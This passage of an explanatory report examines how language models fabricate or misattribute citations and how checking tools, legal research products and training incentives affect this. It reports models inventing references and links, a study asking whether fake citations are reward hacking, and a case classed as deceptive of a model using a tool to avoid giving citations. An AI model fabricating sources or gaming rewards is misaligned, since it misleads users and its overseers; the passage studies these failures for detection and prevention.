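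Because the prompts gave models a real title and a real author, the models had little opportunity to make up a paper. The 50.9% measures how well they complete a reference to a known work, not how often they invent works when someone asks for sources on a topic.

### Fabricated fields and substituted fields

Rao and Callison-Burch call a citation field fabricated if its value has no identifiable source, and substituted if the value belongs to another real paper or to the wrong version of the cited paper. A substituted field suggests that the model found the wrong record, while a fabricated field suggests that it made up a missing value.

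In one case, the researchers asked GPT-5 for a 2016 piece by Yamashita in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, on cancer of the upper urinary tract. GPT-5 returned another 2016 article by Yamashita on the same disease, from the *International Journal of Urology*. That article exists, so the citation isn't fabricated, but someone who pasted it into a manuscript would cite the wrong study.

Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries were wholesale substitutions, defined as entries with at least three substituted fields. Another 895 had one or two wrong fields, and the remaining 463 had a mixture of errors.

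The count of 14 is probably too low. A model judged the fields that simple matching couldn't settle, and in the Yamashita entry it labelled the title, journal and DOI as substituted but the volume, issue and pages as fabricated. The volume, issue and pages match the article GPT-5 returned, so they were substituted too. The entry only just reached the threshold of three substituted fields, and similar entries may have ended up among the 463. A person rechecked 158 fields that the model had called fabricated and agreed on 98, but classed 44 as partly right and 16 as substituted.

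Some of the values counted as fabricated may be correct in another catalogue. Gemini gave pages 539–547 for a 2012 conference paper listed in the answer key as 548–556. Rao and Callison-Burch treat this range as invented, but Gemini could have copied it from a different source, since the transformer paper is also listed with two different page ranges.

### Adding the publisher's record

Rao and Callison-Burch also built a lookup tool called clibib. It takes a DOI, an arXiv number, a web address or a title and fetches the matching record through a service run by the reference manager Zotero, with Crossref as a fallback. No language model writes the record. They tried the tool in two designs:

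- In the one-stage design, the model could use the tool while it searched. It had to find the paper's DOI or address, look up the record and write the final entry.
- In the two-stage design, the model's earlier entry was the starting point. A program looked up the record, and the model then revised its entry to match, without searching again.

Google's software didn't allow the one-stage design, so only the other two models took part in it.

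| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All three |
| Fields right, before and after | 80.9% → 85.3% | 83.6% → 91.5% |
| Entries fully right, before and after | 49.6% → 69.8% | 50.9% → 78.3% |
| Errors corrected | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct fields made wrong | 4.8% | 0.8% |

In the one-stage design, the tool corrected 49.2% of missing fields and 47.5% of partly right ones, but only 18.1% of fabricated fields and 14.9% of substituted ones. This is probably because a model that already has the wrong paper will look up that paper's record.

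The two-stage design did much better on those errors. GPT-5's correction rate rose from 15.1% to 57.1% for substituted fields and by 22 percentage points for fabricated ones. Claude also corrected more fabricated fields, but its correction rate for missing fields fell from 42.6% to 32.2%.

Rao and Callison-Burch credit the improvement to separating the search from the revision, but the two designs also differed in a more basic way. In the two-stage test, the program looked up each paper by its known web address, or by its DOI or title if there was no address, so it started from the right paper even when the model had found the wrong one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a reference usually doesn't have that address, and anyone who does could skip the model and download the record. The 78.3% is therefore closer to a best case than to what a user should expect.

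Even with the known address, only two of the 14 wholesale substitutions became fully correct. This is probably partly because the revision instructions required the model to keep its own entry if the title didn't match the one in the record, as happens when the model has found the wrong paper.

Rao and Callison-Burch also used the lookup tool to help build the answer key, which could exaggerate the gains. When they repeated the comparison in the three subjects where they had also consulted DBLP or PubMed, the two-stage gain in field accuracy was larger (9.8 points against 8.0). That is reassuring, but those databases matched only 148 of the 250 medical papers and 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers in the original sample, so much of the key still came from the same service as the corrections.

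### Whether models that search still invent papers

A test from July 2026 used open questions, which give a model more room to invent. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took 20 medical questions from new systematic reviews of health research published by Cochrane and put them to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search available. They worded each question three ways, as if from a patient, a doctor or a researcher, and ran each version four times.

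The 720 answers contained 7,676 citations that the team could match to a real study and 23 that matched no publication, about 0.3% of the total, all from Claude. Among the matched citations, 3.0% had a wrong detail such as the lead author, year or journal. The rate was 5.9% for Claude, 1.5% for ChatGPT and 0.2% for Gemini.

These rates are far below those in the other tests, partly because Liu and colleagues didn't specify a citation format, so citations could omit details that might have been wrong, such as page numbers. They also accepted a trial's name or a working link as a match. Bernstein and colleagues, who reported 7% fabricated references for ChatGPT-5, counted every article missing from PubMed as fabricated, which could have raised their rate. The low share of invented works is still good evidence that searching prevents most of them.

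Answers with real references can still leave out important studies. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies included in the matching Cochrane review. The chatbots favoured large trials, and each doubling in a trial's size raised by 50% the odds that at least one answer would cite it.

Specialised systems limit invented citations by controlling what the model can cite. OpenScholar, built by the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, searches a fixed collection of 45 million open-access papers, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). It retrieves relevant passages and drafts an answer that cites them. It then criticises the draft, searches again for anything missing and revises, a method that the preprint *OpenScholar* (2024) calls self-feedback.

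In tests, OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts, while GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its citations, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). Sixteen scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of experts 51% of the time. *Nature* published the paper in February 2026, but the preprint dates from November 2024, and GPT-4o had no retrieval in the citation comparison. The comparison therefore shows the value of retrieval but provides little evidence about current chatbots that search. OpenScholar also can't retrieve paywalled papers, and its developers warn that such systems can't fully automate literature reviews, as Nature Asia (2026) reports.

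### Links to pages that never existed

Many chatbots cite web pages instead of formatted references, and some of the addresses are invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from ten systems, all released by 2025. Eight were models with search, and two were deep research agents, which search in many rounds and write long reports.

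If a link failed to open, the team looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If they found one, they classed the link as stale, meaning the page had once existed. Otherwise, they classed it as hallucinated.

The share of links counted as hallucinated ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate and also cited the most links, at 113 per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the rates of most ordinary search models, which shows that long research reports don't have to contain many invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Google's may blend parts of several web addresses, but neither system is open to inspection.

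The archive test can be wrong in both directions. The Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page, so some links classed as hallucinated may have led to real pages that later disappeared. The test also passes any link that opens, even if the page has nothing to do with the claim. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the gaps in the archive make that doubtful.

Models can remove most dead links if they test them before answering. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, and the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same paper also gives 1.8% for GPT-5.1's remaining hallucinated links, which doesn't fit the 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept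 proposing already flagged links, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

### Real cases that don't support the point

Legal research companies added retrieval to their products early, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that kind of claim and found that Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The paper's definition of hallucination included answers that got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support them, so a product could link only to real cases and still have a high rate.

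A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem in the Westlaw and Lexis tools. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, they might give a reasonable-sounding answer, but reading the cited case would show that it doesn't say what they claimed.

Those rates date from 2024, but a newer test also found serious errors. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested survey tools from the same two companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. When asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law.

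The researchers' own system, STARA, scored 83%, which rose to 92% after they corrected the answer key for provisions that government lawyers had left out. They made these corrections only for STARA's apparent errors, so the commercial tools' true scores could also be higher. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, which forced Afane and colleagues to cut the background they gave it. The test measured whether answers were right, so it doesn't show whether either product still invents citations.

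A specialised legal product may not be much better than a general chatbot. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three legal products on 200 American legal research questions, and all four scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But none of the market leaders took part.

Some of these errors arise when the search doesn't return the right case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this with models from late 2026. Demir gave the models 5,314 questions, each with a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asked them to choose what that case had decided. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these".

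Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six chatbot models, still picked a wrong answer on 37.8% of those questions. The old GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 85.6%. The six also included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. These are mostly small, cheap models, and those with a reasoning mode ran on its lowest setting, so the strongest models may do better.

Models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text chose "none of these" more often than the chatbot models. The best of them, Jev, picked a wrong answer in 30.1% of the questions that had no right one. But it also chose "none of these" in 26.2% of the questions that did have a right answer, while every chatbot model did so in under 8%. Demir found that accepting Gemini's answer only when one of these probability models agreed halved the number of wrong citations, but it also sent more questions to a person.

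Checking whether a case exists won't catch a real authority cited for a point it doesn't support. Demir counts 933 matters with this error among the 2,203 in Charlotin's database. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

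## How citation checkers work and what they miss

A citation checker searches for the works that existing references describe. It works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the references, which helps because most reference lists don't show where each entry came from. The difficulty is deciding how far a reference can differ from the closest real record before it counts as false.

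### From a reference list to a flag

Xu and colleagues wrote an open-source program called CiteVerifier for their audit of conference papers. The whole process has five stages:

1. A parser called GROBID splits each reference in a PDF into authors, title, venue and year.
2. CiteVerifier searches for the title, first among references it has already checked, then in DBLP and Google Scholar, and finally on the open web.
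3. If nothing matches, a language model parses the original text again and CiteVerifier repeats the searches, in case the first attempt cut the title in the wrong place.
4. CiteVerifier scores the cited title against each title it found and keeps the highest score. A reference passes if that score is above 0.9.
5. People search by hand for the references that failed.

A parsing mistake can make a correct reference fail the check. Xu and colleagues report that 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or less, which would be about 8,800 of the 2.2 million references in the audit. Only 2,530 reached the human reviewers, because the team had first removed text-extraction errors. If both figures describe the same references, about 70% of the low scores came from garbled text.

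### Comparing titles by letters or by words

CiteVerifier compares titles by edit distance, using the same formula as Sakai and colleagues (1 − d/L). If a reference cites "Attention is all you need" as "Attention is all we need", the titles differ by three edits. The correct title has 25 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/25 = 0.88 and the reference fails. In an 80-character title, the same change would score 0.96 and pass.

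Naser instead measured word overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words two titles share divided by the number of different words in both titles together. "Attention is all we need" and the real title, "Attention is all you need", share four words out of six, an overlap of 0.67. Word order makes no difference, so "All you need is attention" scores 1, although edit distance would reject it.

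Both measures can fail on a real work cited loosely. A 2021 conference paper cited Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The real title spells out "Artificial Neural Networks" and "Case-Based Reasoning" and has a long subtitle. Xu and colleagues' assistants found the paper only after an extensive manual search.

The measured hallucination rate also depends on the choice of cut-off. Nearly all titles from real papers score close to 1, but the scores of titles generated by language models rise gradually, with 50.3% at or below 0.9, and no gap separates real titles from invented ones.

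### Why adding up the fields lets false references through

Written as a formula, Naser's score is

score = 60 × title overlap + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year match

A reference that totals 80 or more counts as confirmed, and one that totals 65 to 79 counts as "probable". The table shows the formula's results for four kinds of reference.

| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
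| Real title and year, entirely wrong authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Confirmed |
| AugMix paper with the wrong title from OpenReview | 46 | 20 | 20 | 86 | Confirmed |
| Invented title with an overlap of 0.5, but the authors and year of a real paper | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | Probable |
| Invented title with an overlap of 0.1, but the authors and year of a real paper | 6 | 20 | 20 | 46 | Hallucinated |

The AugMix result is reasonable, because the reference still leads people to the right paper. CiteVerifier flagged the same title. The first row is a misattributed work that passes, and the third is an invented work under a real name that the checker calls probably real. (An overlap of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds. Two nine-word titles must share six words to reach it.)

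Raising the cut-off to 85 would catch the reference in the first row, but if one of its four author names were correct, it could gain the five points it needs to pass.

Naser's scoring can also count an invented work as a distorted real one. It treats scores below 30 as outright fabrication, but an invented title under real authors' names gets at least 40 if the search finds a paper they published that year, since a correct year alone is worth 20 points. Only 6.0% of the hallucinated citations scored below 30. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing them, but the 6.0% is weak evidence of how often models invent works.

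A checker could instead require every field to pass separately, but this fails if it can use a different record for each field. In the false reference that credits "Attention is all you need" to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, one record has that title and another has those authors. Two tests that sound similar give opposite answers:

- For every field, there is a record that matches it.
- There is one record that matches every field.

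A checker that looks up each part of a citation separately will pass a fabricated citation made from real parts, because each part exists. The checker should instead test whether all the parts belong to the same publication. It should allow for harmless differences within a field, such as initials in place of a first name or a preprint's earlier date, and treat a missing field as unknown rather than as a mismatch.

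### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when fabricated references are rare. Suppose 0.3% of 100,000 references are fabricated, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimates for arXiv and PubMed Central. Suppose also that a checker catches 95% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 0.4% of the real ones. It would flag 285 fabricated references and about 399 real ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

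| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 285 | 399 | 684 |
| Passed | 15 | 99,301 | 99,316 |

Only 285 of the 684 flags (42%) are correct. Real references far outnumber fabricated ones, so a checker that wrongly flags even a small share of the real references produces more false flags than correct ones.

In Xu and colleagues' audit, 739 of the 2,530 flagged references (29%) proved invalid. CiteVerifier wrongly flagged only about 0.08% of the valid references, a much lower rate than in the example, but invalid references made up just 0.03% of the total. If 0.3% had been fabricated and CiteVerifier had caught 95% of them, about 78% of its flags would have been right. The same software's reliability can therefore vary between conferences, depending on how common fabricated references are.

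Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 of their 464 candidates (6.5%). They treated an unmatched title only as a reason to look further, because index gaps, parsing errors and unusual formatting can also prevent a match.

### Benchmarks for different errors

*CiteAudit* compares its own checking tool with six general language models and GPTZero's commercial checker. The generated test set contains 2,500 false references and 3,586 real ones. A second set, taken from actual papers, contains 467 false and 2,889 real. The table shows five of the eight checkers.

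| Checker | False references caught, generated set | Real ones wrongly flagged, generated set | False references caught, actual papers | Real ones wrongly flagged, actual papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s tool | 100% | 4.7% | 100% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.8% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

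*CiteAudit* gives only these overall results, not results for each class of error, so anywhere from none to all of the 691 generated references that GPTZero missed could be author errors.

The results are also inconsistent between the two sets. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in one set and nearly half in the other, while Claude's false alarm rate fell from 94% to 26%. *CiteAudit* found that general models don't reliably search even when told to, which might explain some of the inconsistency. Gemini's figures are closer than one would expect from two separate samples.

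The perfect score of *CiteAudit*'s own tool is hard to reconcile with its published instructions. They tell the judging model to accept shortened author lists and don't give it the DOI, yet some of the false references have deleted authors and others are wrong only in a made-up identifier. Elsewhere, *CiteAudit* states that every field must match exactly. Exact matching would catch these errors, but when the team replaced the judging model with exact comparison, precision (the share of flags that are right) fell to 22.5%. This implies that the exact-comparison version wrongly flagged about 1,600 of the 2,889 real references.

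*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) breaks down results by type of error, using a benchmark of 2,526 references with 14 types. Most language models, judging without search, caught nearly all the obvious faults, such as placeholder authors or a nonexistent venue. Almost every model did worst on two types: a real paper with another paper's author list, and a title one or two words away from a real one. The first type, a misattributed work, is also the one that title matching can't detect.

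A much simpler check, which tested only whether each DOI resolves, caught 21.8% of the false references. It can't detect a false reference that uses another paper's DOI, and fewer than half of the benchmark's real references had a DOI.

Giving a model access to databases helped it find false references but made it accuse many more real ones. In May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of real references without tools and 43.1% with them. Kim and colleagues found that models with tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match for it. Suppose each of three databases lacks 5% of real papers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lacks a given paper is

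1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

while the chance that all three lack it is 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%. In practice the gaps overlap, since an obscure article may be missing everywhere, but waiting for several databases to agree should still remove many false alarms.

Kim and colleagues' program does something like this and passes only unclear cases to a language model. Together, the program and the model caught 99.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. The team treats these results as an upper limit on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

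New papers cause more false alarms because a model hasn't seen them in training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. A tool can also change without notice. Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September on the same references.

Older models seem to have been even worse at judging references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to classify 50 valid and 50 invalid references with search enabled. The models' average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The references may have been unusually misleading, since they came from the audit, or the team may have counted unusable answers as wrong.

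### Independent tests of tools for papers

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five openly available checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found problems with 33.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
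| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references. HalluCiteChecker, from Sakai and colleagues, had the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problems. It searches local copies of only three databases, all centred on computing and related fields.

The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. The tools are also built for different input. HalRef's PDF reader, for example, is for papers in the format that computational linguistics conferences use. But the false alarms are too frequent to dismiss. Badalova and Mayr attribute them to errors in reading PDFs and incomplete records, among other causes, and advise people to check every flag by hand.

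The next table estimates how often a flag would be right if 0.3% of references were fabricated, using the rates from each test.

| Checker and test | Fabrications caught | Real references flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s tool, actual papers | 100% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Kim and colleagues' program with Claude | 99.0% | 3.7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, in *HALLMARK* | 91.6% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
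| RefChecker, in Badalova and Mayr's test | 97.0% | 50.7% | 0.6% |
| GPTZero, in *CiteAudit*, actual papers | 72.4% | 47.0% | 0.5% |

These percentages are rough, because the tests count wrong details as well as invented works, and the real references in them may be harder to check than average. CiteVerifier had far fewer false alarms on real papers, partly because it ignores authors. A publisher that wants to catch misattributed works will have to accept more false alarms. ICLR ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to Kim and colleagues. The conference rejected papers only for hallucinations it had confirmed.

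### Looking up court cases

American case citations are easier to check in one respect, because the volume, reporter and page identify the decision. CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, belongs to the nonprofit Free Law Project. The nonprofit's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) introduced a way for other software to check citations against the database, because the older service handled only one citation at a time.

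The newer service finds every case citation in a block of text and searches for each among about 18.1 million citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists the main codes it returns:

- 200 means CourtListener has a case at that volume and page.
- 404 means the reporter exists but CourtListener has no case there.
- 400 means the reporter isn't in the system, as with "33 Umbrella 422".
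- 300 means the citation fits more than one case, usually because the reporter's abbreviation is ambiguous.

A code of 200 doesn't confirm the case name. The service returns the record it found, and the user or their software has to compare the names. The citations for "Petersen" and "Holliday", two of the invented opinions in *Mata*, each point to the first page of a real decision. If CourtListener has those decisions, the service would report both citations as found. The service also doesn't cover statutes or law journals.

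Comparing names also causes false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a reviewer's test of a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker caught the citations the reviewer had made up, but it also rejected real cases whose names the brief had abbreviated. It gave real cases with only a Westlaw number the same "not found" message as the invented ones.

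Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether language models could do better. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, inserted errors into half of them, and added 300 model-written summaries of what cases had decided. The best system, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the errors, compared with 63.1% without those tools. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives the share caught for each type of error.

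| Error | Caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% |
| Name belongs to a different case | 97.1% |
| Case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page within the right case | 18.2% |

The system was very good at finding fabricated citations, which can be checked against a database. It did badly on page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack the official pagination. Only 47.6% of its flags were right, even though about a quarter of the citations contained an error. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer, a smaller share of its flags would be right.

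The test included 129 correct citations that CourtListener's look-up couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0% of them, and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, wrongly flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 did better because it kept looking elsewhere, but this takes time. It averaged 16.9 steps per excerpt and hit the 30-step limit in more than a third of excerpts. It also found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 instead of 276.

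Courts could run similar checks when people file documents, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but people without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription would struggle to contest a false alarm. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers all its jurisdictions, and one Canadian tribunal said that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. However, CanLII doesn't allow automated searches.

Companies are also selling more ambitious checkers. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepards and KeyCite* (2026) describes one that looks for invented cases, altered quotations and misrepresented decisions. Filevine's chief executive says it matches or outperforms the leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Confirming that would require an independent test that counts false alarms.

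### Checks that need no database

Different models tend to cite the same real papers but invent different ones, so agreement between models is some evidence that a reference is real. Naser found that 16.5% of titles cited by only one model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles cited by two models and 95.6% of titles cited by three or more.

The contrast is probably smaller in practice. If the figures include the answers that models chose from a supplied list, much of the agreement was automatic. Models from the same family also give more of the same titles than other models do. The lists from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano overlapped by 0.54, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for most pairs, so agreement between those two models is weaker evidence.

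Because the filter compares titles, a real work credited to the wrong author can pass. A nonexistent work, such as the education article credited to Ben Williamson, can also pass if several models fabricate the same one. And the filter discards real but little-known papers that only one model cites, which may be the ones a specialist needs.

Naser also trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated citations from their text alone. It uses 27 features, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and whether the reference contains "et al." Hallucinated citations had slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07), and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.876, where guessing would score 0.5. On citations from models it hadn't seen in training, its average AUC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

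The classifier learned from labels produced by Naser's own scoring system, and many of the citations labelled as hallucinated were real papers that narrowly missed 80 points. It may therefore have partly learned what lowers that score. Its accuracy was 79.1% on data in which 42% of citations counted as hallucinated. If it had the same error rate on real citations, it would wrongly flag about 21,000 of the 99,700 real references in the earlier example. Naser suggests using it as a first filter before a database search, which is sensible only if nobody treats a flag as proof that a citation is fabricated.

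### Works that databases lack, and false entries they hold

The tests probably understate how often checkers raise false alarms about old, foreign and obscure works. *HALLMARK*'s main real references are in English and come almost entirely from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Naser didn't cover law, the humanities or literature in other languages. A historian's bibliography might cite archives, regional journals and books without DOIs. If databases lacked 5% of the works in a genuine list of 200, a checker would wrongly flag ten of them.

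People can make the same mistake after a long search. Xu and colleagues list "Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matrix game" as an invalid title that recurs in seven papers. But it seems to be real, because game theorists cite a 1962 article with that title by the Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii. Settling whether a work like this exists may require a scanned journal volume or a librarian.

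False entries in databases cause the opposite error. A checker that accepts Google Scholar's stubs, for example, could pass a citation to an article that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues found one supposed 2018 article on detecting hardware tampering that appears only in such stubs. Its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, but the team couldn't rule out that the citations referred to a restricted paper.

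*CiteAudit* deals with this by instructing its checker to reject a match supported only by another paper's bibliography. That rule wouldn't catch references to the Zenodo records for nonexistent journals, which have their own pages and DOIs. A reference copied from one of them would match a single record in every field, so the checker would have to find out whether the journal exists.

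## Training models to cite truthfully or decline

A checker can reject a false reference only after a model has written it. Training might prevent false references by teaching models to give the references they have learned well and otherwise to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. But most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing when unsure.

### Why guessing pays

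If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with only a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with made-up details.

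They propose putting a confidence target, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table works this out for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
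|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 target, but its own formula gives 3.)

Whether a model should give a reference or decline also depends on what the scorer checks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting a title right and, independently, a 50% chance of getting the authors right, and the target is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the scorer checks only the title, answering is worth an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. If both fields must be right, the chance of success falls to 45% and answering is worth 0.45 − 0.55 × 3 = −1.2 points. Scoring by title alone would therefore encourage misattributed works, even with a penalty for wrong answers. The most honest reply might be to give the title and leave out the authors, but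 right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for omitting doubtful details.

Search doesn't remove the incentive. When a search finds nothing convincing, a guess still has a higher expected score than an admission.

### Whether chatbot training leads to more invented references

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models at four stages of training, from the base model to the finished chatbot. Twelve versions answered 900 questions on US case law, scientific literature and medicine. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

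| | Question alone | Question plus a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

When asked for a longer answer with no mention of citations, the trained models had a rate of about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The 73.7% figure depends on a correction to the automatic checking. Without that correction, the rate is 57.2%, still far above the rate for the question alone.

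Further training may have changed how readily models cite more than how accurately they do it, so the base models weren't necessarily more careful. Across all prompts, the base models cited something in about 15% of their answers, compared with about 80% for the finished chatbots. When Chen and colleagues asked the base and chat versions of one Qwen3 model for a fixed number of references, the chat version got slightly more of them completely right.

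Naboulsi asked whether this is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to encourage. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would reward invented ones. A simple classifier given only surface features of the citations ranked the finished chatbot's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because the chatbot's answer had more citations.

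But most of the increase in fabrication came when the base model was first trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions about real but obscure works, and it didn't. Naboulsi calls reward hacking possible but unproven, since following the instruction to cite could produce the same results. That seems right, because only an experiment that changed the reward could settle whether reward hacking was the cause.

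When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, only 31.9% of answers included a citation, compared with 67.7% when the prompt contained the question alone. The instruction presumably also prevented some real citations. Naboulsi counted a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, so the total for fabricated citations includes both misattributed and invented works.

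### What developers report about abstention

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, where Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked, says its GPT-5 thinking-mini admits uncertainty much more often than the older o4-mini.

Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% of a set of difficult questions right without web search in spring 2026, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card. Anthropic also calculates a net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Under this scoring, a model still gains on average by giving a reference that has a 40% chance of being false. Someone compiling a bibliography would want a much stricter target.

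Later models aren't always more cautious. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, so wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in an outside test, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

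Accuracy can also improve for each claim without improving much for whole answers. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.5 was about 23% better than GPT-5.4 on single claims, while the chance of any error in an answer improved by only 3%. GPT-5.5 put more claims in each answer. For example, suppose the error rate per claim falls by 23%, from 2% to 1.54%, while the number of claims rises from 20 to 25. The chance of at least one error is then

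- 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33.2% before
- 1 − 0.9846²⁵ ≈ 32.2% after

which is a relative improvement of about 3%. Longer reference lists would have the same effect.

None of these results includes a count of invented references, let alone a count for each of the three types. The closest test, in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks whether a model uses a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classes it as deceptive. However, a model could pass this test while inventing citations.

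### Rewards for abstaining and for references found by search

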